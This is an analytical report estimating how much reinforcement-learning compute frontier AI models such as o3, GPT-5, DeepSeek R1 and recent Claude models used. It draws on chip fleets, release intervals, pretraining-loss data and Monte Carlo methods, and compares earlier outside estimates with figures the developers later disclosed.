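| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Meta's total, less recommender systems | 7.8 × 10^27 |
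| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Two known data centres | 4.8 × 10^27 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its chips were in two data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, which outsiders had studied closely. Google and Meta have the widest ranges. Their total chip counts are fairly well known, but Google puts about half of its machine-learning compute into its cloud business, and nobody outside knows how the rest is divided between DeepMind and other products. Third parties estimated that Meta's recommender systems, which choose posts and advertisements, used roughly half of its compute in mid-2025. Meta then shifted heavily towards frontier AI, so that split may have been out of date by December.

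The evidence on Anthropic's computing capacity is inconsistent. An internal OpenAI memo put it at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 70% of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was reportedly only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. To explain the gap, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year and that its Amazon chips are relatively cheap. One Amazon campus in Indiana alone gave Anthropic about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is a reasonable floor for its total capacity.

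Fleet estimates also go out of date quickly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 2.3 million H100s for the quarter, almost twice the company's estimated fleet nine months earlier. Rental prices had risen by about 30% by May, which would lower the number to 1.7 million. Chips also move between companies. SpaceXAI agreed in 2026 to rent Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, so anyone still using the December 2025 figures would credit those chips to SpaceXAI.

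Even for Meta, the top of Epoch AI's range is less than three times the bottom. The share of a fleet that one RL run uses is far more uncertain.

### The share one run could take

Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between answering customers' requests and R&D in 2025, which halves the ceiling. Much of the R&D half goes to experiments. A million H100-equivalents could support dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time, so there is no reason to assume that one run uses them all.

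Denain and Wu estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went to final training runs, the runs that produced released models. For OpenAI in 2024, they estimated 9.6% of about $5 billion. They compared this with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed R&D compute spending of $141 million and $216 million in their Hong Kong listing documents. Most of the two companies' models are published, so Denain and Wu could estimate the compute for each final run and convert it to dollars. They matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, because a developer pays for training before releasing the model. Final runs took 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

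The share of spending that MiniMax devoted to final runs depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. The estimate for Hailuo 02 ranges from $5 million to $51 million, and leaving out all the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to devote more of their spending to final runs, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't clearly fit it.

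The next table applies these shares to OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, again for three months.

| Chips counted | Number of H100-equivalents | FLOP at full use | FLOP at 5–20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 1.74 million | 1.4 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^26 to 2.7 × 10^27 |
| R&D half | 870,000 | 6.8 × 10^27 | 3.4 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27 |
| 22.6% of R&D | 197,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 7.7 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^26 |
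| 9.6% of R&D | 84,000 | 6.5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 |

The bottom row is close to the result for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, but it is a guess rather than a ceiling, because the 9.6% is an average over a year and final runs come in bursts. A company with a constant fleet could match that average by giving 38% of its R&D chips to one run for three months and none to final runs for the other nine. The bottom row would then be four times higher.

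The average also dates from 2024, when RL compute was still small, and it measures spending rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them. Denain and Wu note that a dollar spent on R&D may therefore buy fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final runs, which would make the final runs' share of FLOP higher than their share of spending.

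However, a single RL run would get only part of the 9.6%, which has to cover pretraining, fine-tuning and RL for every released model. OpenAI's average fleet in 2025 was about 900,000 H100-equivalents by the calculation above. If half went to R&D and 9.6% of that to final runs, final runs used the equivalent of 43,000 H100s all year. At 5–20% utilisation, those chips would have performed 7 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in total for o3, GPT-5 and everything else OpenAI released. Pretraining achieves higher utilisation than this, so the total for all stages could be somewhat higher.

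Anthropic's statement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that one run can take much less. According to the company, the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model (Willison, 2025). At $2 per GPU-hour, $30 million buys 15 million GPU-hours, enough to run 5,000 H100s for the 125 days between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and that of its predecessor. Anthropic's compute bill was about 40% of OpenAI's at the time. If its fleet was in the same proportion, it had roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents, and training the model would have used about 3% of them, with RL accounting for only part of that training.

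### Why runs do not fit neatly between releases

The method assumes that RL starts after the previous release and ends before the next one. The table lists the main releases of two developers whose models now come out close together. It leaves out smaller models and some intermediate versions, so the true intervals are shorter than the table shows.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
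| OpenAI | o1-preview (September), o1 (December) | o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) | GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5, GPT-6, GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June), Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Opus 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (August), Opus 4.5 (November) | Opus 4.6 (February), Mythos Preview (April), Fable 5 (June), Fable 5.1 (August), Opus 5.5 (September) |

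OpenAI announced the launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), nearly four months after it released o3. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 20% utilisation could perform 2 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1 after only 29 days, in which the same cluster could perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But work on GPT-5.2 almost certainly began before GPT-5.1's release on 12 November, because a complete RL run that began after that date would have had at most a few weeks before OpenAI needed a finished model to test. The lower figure would also mean that OpenAI had a quarter as much compute available for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-5, even though its fleet was growing more than fourfold that year.

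Training runs often overlapped even when releases were further apart. OpenAI demonstrated an early version of o3 on 20 December 2024, 15 days after it released o1. Much of o3's RL must therefore have taken place before the interval the method assigns to it. Anthropic post-trained four models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2) in the same batch, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's December post. The time between these releases would be almost no help in estimating how long each run lasted.

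Developers don't release every model, either. Kaplan's charts include Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that were still internal in December. The August model predicted text about as well as Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. Any RL on these internal models also used chips, but release dates don't show it.

Overlapping runs can each last longer than the interval between releases, but they have to share chips. Suppose a developer releases a model every two months and spends four months on RL for each one. Two runs are then always under way, and if each has half the chips, each uses as much compute as a two-month run on all of them. The interval method therefore gets compute right in this case, although it underestimates duration. The method fails for a single model that gets more than its share of the chips. Over a long series of releases, total compute still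 can't exceed what the fleet could do in that time, so dividing that capacity by the number of models gives a valid ceiling on the average per model, though not on any one run. The only adjustment needed is a margin for work that began before the first date.

Safety testing before release changes the time available for RL only if the new model and the previous one spend different amounts of time in testing. A finished model may wait weeks for safety checks, but the developer could start on the next model during that wait. If both models spend four weeks in testing, the window for RL starts and ends four weeks earlier, so its length stays the same.

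The ceiling is harder to set when RL continues from an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model). If Anthropic had trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet by adding RL to the weights of Claude 3.6, the four months between their releases would limit only the added RL, and some of the RL behind the later model could date from before June 2024. An estimate of the compute used for the latest improvement would leave out the earlier RL, but an estimate of all the RL compute that shaped the released weights has to include it.

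Estimates based on release dates can also be wrong because developers change how they use their chips. According to 机器之心, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. He wanted the time for security and alignment research, but the delay could in principle free chips for RL on existing models.

### How to tell whether two releases share a base model

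If two models share a pretrained base, the developer didn't have to pretrain a new one for the later model, whose training may consist almost entirely of post-training. RL could then have used a larger share of the final run's compute. For example, if Kourabi and Patel are right about OpenAI's reuse of the GPT-4o base, 18 months of improvement in its models came from post-training alone. Until late 2026, outsiders had to take such claims largely on trust or look for indirect signs.

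One such sign is the tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's base can't just be GPT-4's with more training. A shared tokeniser proves little, though, since a developer can use the same one for many bases. Another test is to ask a model about events from successive months and see when its knowledge runs out. Two models with the same base should start to fail at about the same date. These dates can be hard to compare because the decline is often gradual, developers can add newer text in midtraining, and some models refuse to answer where others guess. Prices are even less reliable. OpenAI charged six times as much per output token for o1 as for GPT-4o, which, without other evidence, would suggest that o1 was a much larger model.

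The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026 are better evidence. Pretraining loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the base model gives to the token that actually comes next, so a lower loss means better prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) uses perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that its base model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40.5%.

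OpenAI measured 13 base models on the same sample of its own code, which the models had not seen in training. Anthropic used different data and units. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, relays Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

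| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o, as one would expect if it started from GPT-4o's base. o3's loss differs from GPT-4o's by 0.002, compared with 0.028 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026, so 0.002 is about five weeks of progress at that pace. A little extra training on the same base could explain the difference, as could noise, since OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small. The three Claude Sonnets have the same loss to three decimal places over eight months, so they very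 plausibly share a base too.

But models with different bases can also have similar losses. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also score similarly. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 use different tokenisers, so they are very unlikely to share a base. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the change of tokeniser, which would make comparisons between models with different tokenisers unreliable. This would not affect comparisons among GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which all use the newer tokeniser.

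Kaplan describes ways that loss can change without a real change in the model's eventual ability. For example, a developer can reduce the learning rate differently near the end of pretraining and get a worse loss but an equally good model after RL. Small differences or similarities in loss are therefore weak evidence of whether a base is new or old. The case for o1 and o3 is strong because the loss data agrees with what Kourabi and Patel reported eleven months earlier.

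From 2026 onwards, it is harder to assume that OpenAI's models share a base. Cotra and Denain find that the loss of its models has fallen about seven times faster since February, at 0.156 per year, so the company has evidently been pretraining better models again. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues that five to six months separated a new base in about March from the one behind GPT-6.2. gw puts the largest training runs at three to four months and suggests that OpenAI may have run several of increasing size with some overlap. If so, pretraining and RL competed for chips during 2026 in a way they hadn't when OpenAI was reusing GPT-4o. The base behind GPT-6.2 would also have existed by about September, roughly two months before the model's release in November, which leaves time for some RL and testing but not for a long RL run after pretraining.

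### From capability gains to compute

When loss stays level and capability rises, something other than better pretraining must have caused the improvement. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits RL with much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3, and few would dispute that. GPT-4.5 supports the same conclusion, because it scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly better base.

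We can't infer how much compute a gain took from its size. The score rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 but by only 6.5 from o1 to o3, although OpenAI's chart shows o3 with ten times the training compute of o1. The first gain was larger because o1, unlike GPT-4o, learned to reason at length before answering. Longer reasoning uses more tokens on each benchmark question, so part of the gain comes from compute used after training.

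The 7.6-point gain from Claude 3.6 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not a reliable measure of how much RL compute grew. If each tenfold increase in RL compute added 6.5 points, the gain would imply about 15 times as much. But Claude 3.7 was the first Claude that could reason at length, so the step resembles the one from GPT-4o to o1, for which no ratio is known. A better recipe could also account for part of the gain. Test conditions differed too, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public.

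The relationship between loss and capability isn't stable over time either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years it covers as over the two before, speeding up around April 2024. OpenAI's loss improved only slowly during most of that period. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but METR, the evaluation group that published Cotra and Denain's analysis, saw no comparable acceleration in ECI, according to 机器之心. An outsider therefore can't subtract a standard amount for pretraining from an ECI score and convert the rest to RL compute.

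The loss data supports the assumption that o1 and o3 are the same size, so estimates for o3 based on OpenAI's disclosed tenfold ratio don't need a correction for model size.

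## How are the separate estimates combined into one range?

Applied to OpenAI's o3, the methods described so far give figures for RL compute that run from about 10^23 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Evidence | o3's RL compute, FLOP | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Open models' RL runs | Probably above 10^23 | OpenAI used at least as much as developers with fewer chips |
| OpenAI's chart | Ten times o1's | The axis shows RL compute |
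| R1 as a stand-in for o1, times ten | 4 × 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^25 | Similar scores mean similar RL, after adjusting for size and tokens |
| Amodei's remark of January 2025 | Below about 10^26 | He was right about OpenAI, and little changed before April |
| OpenAI's whole fleet between the two releases | Below 5 × 10^27 | The fleet estimate is right, and the run took place between the releases |

### Epoch AI's conclusion about o1 and o3

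In May 2025, Epoch AI weighed all of this evidence except the fleet ceiling. It concluded that the RL runs for o1, and most likely for o3, were smaller than the largest training runs of the time, but probably not by many orders of magnitude. The largest runs exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The first model above that level in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, which Epoch AI estimates used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in total.

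Part of the argument is deduction. If o1's RL used as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for R1's, then o3's RL took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventeenth of 10^26. If no developer had spent close to hundreds of millions of dollars on an RL run, then at the prices of the time no run had come close to 10^26 FLOP.

The premises, however, are Epoch AI's judgements that the chart's axis showed RL compute, that R1's similar scores made it a reasonable baseline for o1, and that Amodei's guesses about his competitors were worth relying on. Epoch AI was less sure about o3 than about o1, which is reasonable because Amodei wrote after OpenAI had demonstrated an early o3 but three months before it released the final version.

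The claim that o3 was not far below the largest runs has the weakest support. It relies on the open models' runs above 10^23 FLOP, which only make a larger run at OpenAI plausible. Even if OpenAI used at least 10^23 FLOP, "not many orders of magnitude" could still mean a thousandfold gap.

### Multiplying uncertain factors

Most of these estimates are products of several uncertain numbers, and multiplying all the low values together and then all the high values gives a range that is too wide. The usual remedy is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each input, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this thousands of times.

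Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI paid to train GPT-4.5 has three uncertain factors. It puts the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, the run at 90 to 165 days and the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Each range goes from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so Epoch AI sees a 10% chance that the true value is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher. Three draws might look like this:

| H100s | Days | Price per chip-hour | Cost |
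|---|---|---|---|
| 55,000 | 140 | $1.80 | $333 million |
| 90,000 | 110 | $2.60 | $618 million |
| 45,000 | 100 | $2.20 | $238 million |

After 10,000 draws, the computer sorts the costs from lowest to highest. The 1,000th is the 10th percentile, the 5,000th is roughly the median and the 9,000th is the 90th percentile. If each factor is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the median is about $390 million and the 10th to 90th percentile range is $205 million to $750 million. Multiplying the three factors' 10th percentiles together, and then their 90th percentiles, gives a wider range of $130 million to $1.19 billion. If the factors are independent, the chance that all three are below their 10th percentiles is only one in a thousand.

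In the same source, Epoch AI assumed that training OpenAI's reasoning models, up to the version of o3 that OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024, took 1–30% of the compute of their base model. It also assumed that GPT-4o, the presumed base of the larger ones, took 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying the extremes gives 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the two factors are independent and log-normal, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 1.9 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP, with a median of 1.2 × 10^24. The figure for o3 is probably in the upper half of this range, because o3 took ten times as much compute as o1.

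Sampling can't correct a wrong assumption about what the factors are. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI thought it very possible that o3 was based on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. If the two bases took different amounts of compute, assuming the wrong one would move the whole range up or down.

### Why agreement between methods can mislead

The range based on GPT-4o and the range based on R1 overlap almost completely, but this is confirmation only if the two estimates are independent. Combining two independent estimates should narrow the range. If each could be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, their average (on a logarithmic scale) could be wrong by a factor of only about 5.

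Combining estimates that share an input narrows the range much less than combining independent ones. If four fifths of the uncertainty in each estimate, measured as the variance of its logarithm, comes from the same figure for R1, the average could still be wrong by a factor of almost 9. Epoch AI does not explain where its 1–30% range came from, but R1 was one of very few documented RL runs it could have used, so the two ranges for o3 may well not be independent.

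Even more of the estimates share an assumption about utilisation. The GPU-hours for R1, Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Olmo all convert to roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 30% utilisation, and to about 2.5 × 10^22 at 5%. The three estimates agree because the developers disclosed similar amounts of chip time, so their agreement is not evidence that 30% is right. Utilisation of 5% would also weaken Epoch AI's case that o3 was not far below the largest runs, because Llama-Nemotron Ultra would no longer be above 10^23 FLOP.

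A shared utilisation figure can also make two estimates agree by accident. Erdil's estimate of about $1 million for R1's RL matches the higher of Amodei's two figures only if RL used chips as efficiently as pretraining, as Erdil assumes. If RL was six times less efficient, Erdil's 6 × 10^23 FLOP would have cost about $6 million, while Amodei's $1 million would have bought only about 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates would then differ sixfold, whether compared in dollars or in FLOP.

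Sometimes separate estimates rely on the same person or organisation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate of around 500,000 GPUs for OpenAI at the start of 2025, close to the 460,000 H100-equivalents used to set the ceiling for o3. But the estimate comes from Epoch AI's Josh You, and the ceiling relies on Epoch AI's fleet data, so the two figures are hardly independent.

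In a simulation, the solution is to draw each shared input once per run and use that value in every estimate. Denain and Wu did this in their study of R&D spending, which used 50,000 draws. They reasoned that utilisation and chip prices mostly reflect market-wide conditions, so in each draw they applied one utilisation figure and one price to all the models. Separate draws for each model would have let high and low values partly cancel in the total, making the result look more precise than it was.

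The same approach works for several estimates of one model. An estimator can write each estimate as a product, mark the inputs that appear more than once, and draw each of those only once. The estimates for o3 then contain little that is independent of R1. The main exception is Amodei's knowledge of Anthropic's own runs, although Epoch AI relied on the cost of DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model, to convert his dollar figures to FLOP.

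### A range for o3

For o3, the floor of 10^23 FLOP and the ceiling of 5 × 10^27 FLOP don't make a useful range, because they don't exclude values that someone might otherwise have believed. They are almost five orders of magnitude apart, the ceiling is more than ten times Grok 3's total, and the floor isn't a strict minimum. Counting from the release of o1-preview in September 2024, to allow for work that began early, would raise the ceiling further.

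Replacing the fleet ceiling with Amodei's testimony lowers the upper end to about 10^26 FLOP. The range still spans three orders of magnitude, but it is now low enough to show that o3's RL used less compute than the largest training runs, if the testimony is reliable.

The upper end can come down a little more. In September 2025, Epoch AI listed o3 among the leading models trained with less than three times GPT-4's compute. With GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, o3's total would be below 6.3 × 10^25. Subtracting Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o leaves at most 2.5 × 10^25 for RL. This is another judgement by the same organisation, so it deserves little extra weight. But xAI still presented RL that matched pretraining as new in July 2025, so it would have been remarkable that April.

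The low end of the R1-based range, 4 × 10^23, assumes 30% utilisation, which was probably too high for R1. Allowing for that, a reasonable range for o3's RL compute is 2 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, with a midpoint of about 2.5 × 10^24. This is meant as an 80% range, and its endpoints are a judgement. If the uncertainty is log-normal, there is about a one in four chance that the true figure is above 10^25 and a 3% chance that it is above 10^26.

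Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its model database, grades estimates by their 90% intervals, which extend in each direction by a factor of 3 for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Estimates that depend almost entirely on plausible ranges for undisclosed inputs are usually graded "speculative", and the estimate of o3's RL compute belongs in that group. A factor of 31 either side of the same midpoint gives a range of 8 × 10^22 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

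A single disclosure can narrow an estimate considerably. Epoch AI used Anthropic's comment that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to estimate the model's total compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a range of less than one order of magnitude. For RL compute alone, the comment provides only an upper bound.

### Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5

For GPT-5, Epoch AI put RL at 10–200% of pretraining compute. Its median estimate for both stages together was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and it thought the total was probably below 10^26. The calculation behind such a total is

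total = pretraining × (1 + RL share)

The logarithmic midpoint of 10% and 200% is about 45%. If RL used 45% as much compute as pretraining, a total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 3.5 × 10^25 for pretraining and 1.5 × 10^25 for RL. A model with 100 billion active parameters would reach that pretraining figure with about 58 trillion tokens. The pretraining figure is also close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, as it should be if Kourabi and Patel are right that GPT-5 used the same base model.

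The next table keeps pretraining at 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP and changes only the share.

| RL as a share of pretraining | RL compute, FLOP | Total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 45% | 1.6 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 |
| 100% | 3.5 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| 200% | 7.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

RL compute varies by a factor of 20, but total compute varies by a factor of less than 3. The total passes 10^26 FLOP only when RL compute reaches about 186% of pretraining compute, which is why Epoch AI could doubt that GPT-5 crossed that line while knowing so little about its RL. The 5 × 10^25 FLOP figure therefore doesn't establish the amount of RL.

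The share is so uncertain mainly because RL compute was growing fast when OpenAI trained GPT-5. Epoch AI's range for the earlier reasoning models was 1–30%, and a tenfold increase, like the one from o1 to o3, would raise that to 10–300%. xAI's claim about Grok 4 suggests that at least one company had reached about 100% by July 2025.

As with R1, the RL share also depends on whether it is measured in chip time or FLOP. If a company gave each stage the same number of chip-hours, RL's share of FLOP would be 44% at the midpoints of Denain and Wu's utilisation ranges, or 14% with the lower RL range in their appendix.

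Epoch AI gave reasons to think OpenAI could not have scaled RL much further for GPT-5. More RL would have required more experiments and high-quality training tasks, which take time and compute, and competitors were pressuring OpenAI to release a new model. Epoch AI's best guess was that OpenAI had scaled post-training as far as it could on a model smaller than GPT-4.5. It also estimated that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. This explains how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 with less training compute, but it doesn't show where in the 10–200% range the RL share lay.

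### When two estimates contradict each other

Epoch AI has published two sets of evidence about GPT-4.5's compute that seem to conflict. Its list of large models gives a total of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The cluster size and duration from its cost estimate imply around 2 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation, about three times as much. Even the low values for cluster size and duration give 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The lower figure comes from benchmark scores. Epoch AI fitted curves to the scores of models with known training compute, then used the curves to estimate other models' compute from their scores. It tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. A threefold error is therefore not unusual, and the two figures for GPT-4.5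 don't really contradict each other.

The hardware figure deserves more weight because Epoch AI had better evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and duration than about its FLOP. The hardware figure also fits better with the claim that GPT-4.5 very likely used more compute than GPT-5. At 6.4 × 10^25, GPT-4.5 would be only slightly above the median estimate for GPT-5, and "very likely" would be hard to justify. Averaging the two figures, to get about 1.1 × 10^26, would give the weaker method equal weight. If neither estimate were clearly better, a range that includes both would be safer.

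Epoch AI chose not to use benchmark scores for o1 and o3, because reasoning models' scores also depend on the compute they use while answering. It listed both as probably above 10^25 FLOP in total but gave no figure for either.

Sometimes the estimates do contradict each other, and at least one input has to change. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. Then McCandlish put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26. In a comment on backslashN's post, Nesov reasoned that because the statement covered only most of the models, the larger Mythos and Fable models could still be above 10^26, but some of the Opus models were probably below it.

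Nesov then revised several inputs together. His old guess had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens, which gives 6NT ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. His new guess has 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A smaller model also costs less to run, so Anthropic's profit margin at its published prices would have come out too high. He therefore lowered his assumed utilisation from 60–70% to about 40%, and he switched the training format from 8-bit to 16-bit.

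If he had changed only the training total, his estimates for size, price and profit would have been inconsistent with one another. But other sets of inputs also fit. With the old ratio of 120 tokens per parameter, any model with fewer than about 370 billion active parameters would also take less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

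## How close did the estimates come once figures were disclosed?

Two developers have published figures that outsiders had tried to estimate. DeepSeek disclosed the chip time and cost of R1's RL, which Ege Erdil had estimated from token counts in January 2025. Anthropic published an upper limit on the training compute of most of its 2026 models, and Vladimir Nesov had made detailed guesses about some of them. Erdil's estimate was too high and Nesov's guesses probably were too, but Erdil's estimate of cost was much closer than his estimate of FLOP.

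### The estimate for R1

Erdil estimated that the RL for R1-Zero and R1 together took 6 × 10^23 FLOP and 490,000 GPU-hours, and cost roughly $1 million. DeepSeek disclosed 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1's own stages, or 142,000 in all. At the $2 per GPU-hour that both assumed, the RL cost $284,000, so Erdil's cost estimate was 3.5 times too high. That is a good result for an estimate that relied on charts and guesses from earlier DeepSeek work. The disclosed cost also lies between Amodei's figures of $0.1 million and $1 million, though he tied neither to a model.

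The comparison in FLOP takes more work, because DeepSeek published hours and not operations. The hours do set a ceiling. An H800 performs at most about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so 100,000 GPU-hours yield at most

100,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP

All 142,000 hours yield at most 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below Erdil's estimate. At 5% utilisation, they yield about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

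Generating the rollouts in 8-bit arithmetic would raise the ceiling by only a seventh, to 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. On the standard count, generation takes 2NT operations and the update takes 6NT. Because 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 16-bit, generation would take only as long as NT operations in 16-bit, and the chips would finish 8NT operations in the time they would otherwise need for 7NT. If the update also ran in 8-bit, the ceiling would double to 10^24 FLOP and Erdil's figure would no longer be impossible. But reaching that figure would require the chips to average about 60% of their 8-bit peak throughout the RL, whereas Erdil's own totals for FLOP and GPU-hours imply only about 17%.

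DeepSeek's figures for steps and rollouts allow a much narrower estimate. At an average of 4,000 to 10,000 tokens per rollout, R1-Zero's RL took 0.8 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If R1's own stages ran at the same utilisation, the RL for both models took 1.1 × 10^22 to 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, and Erdil's estimate was 20 to 55 times too high. These totals leave out attention, which he partly included, but even if they were doubled to allow for it, his figure would still be at least ten times too high.

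### Two errors that partly cancelled

The next table compares Erdil's inputs with the figures for R1-Zero, the only part of the RL where each input can be compared. The disclosure-side values for tokens per rollout, utilisation and FLOP are calculated from DeepSeek's data rather than reported by DeepSeek.

| Input or result | Erdil | R1-Zero | Erdil's value relative to R1-Zero's |
|---|---|---|---|
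| Prompts per step | 1,024 | 32 | 32 times |
| Rollouts per prompt | 64 | 16 | 4 times |
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 | 0.8 times |
| Tokens per rollout | 4,000 | 4,000–10,000 | 0.4–1 times |
| FLOP per parameter per token | 8 | 10 | 0.8 times |
| Utilisation, 16-bit peak | 34% | 2–5% | 6–16 times |
| Total FLOP | 6 × 10^23 | 0.8–2 × 10^22 | 30–80 times |
| GPU-hours | 490,000 | 101,000 | 4.9 times |

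The FLOP estimate was too high because of the batch size. Erdil assumed 65,536 rollouts per step, 128 times the 512 that DeepSeek used. Most of that gap came from the number of prompts, the input Erdil had said he was least sure of. His other inputs were about right or slightly low, so they offset a little of the error.

The second large mistake was assuming too high a utilisation, which lowered the estimated GPU-hours and partly offset the effect of the oversized batch. If Erdil had used the true batch size and kept his other inputs, his method would have given about 3,800 GPU-hours, or less than $8,000. R1-Zero's RL actually cost $202,000, so correcting the worst input would have turned an estimate about five times too high into one 26 times too low. The $1 million estimate was fairly accurate in large part by luck, so it is weak evidence of how well the token method would work on another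 model.

The error in R1's FLOP estimate also carried over to the estimate for o3. Scaling the corrected R1 figure by the same factor of ten gives 1 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^24, before any adjustment for the size of OpenAI's model. That is around the bottom of the 2 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP range that seemed reasonable for o3 when all the evidence was combined.

### Anthropic's 10^26 statement

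The second case allows a less direct comparison, because Anthropic disclosed only an upper limit on total training compute, not a figure for RL. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish said that most of that year's Claude models, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with considerably less.

News reports differ on who disclosed the figure. IT之家 credits McCandlish, whereas Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) credits an article that Jared Kaplan published the same day. The accounts are compatible, since Faisal writes that Kaplan's article repeats McCandlish's figure, and backslashN quotes a sentence about it from the article. According to backslashN, the clarification that the total includes post-training and RL came from a separate post by McCandlish, so readers who saw only coverage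 of Kaplan's article could easily miss it.

The clarification matters because a remark by Kaplan could suggest that RL compute comes on top of the 10^26. According to 机器之心, he added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and RL all need large amounts of it. He was more likely describing the company's R&D as a whole, where RL includes failed reward schemes and tests of new tasks. If so, the compute for the final RL run would fall within the limit, and the rest of the RL compute would not.

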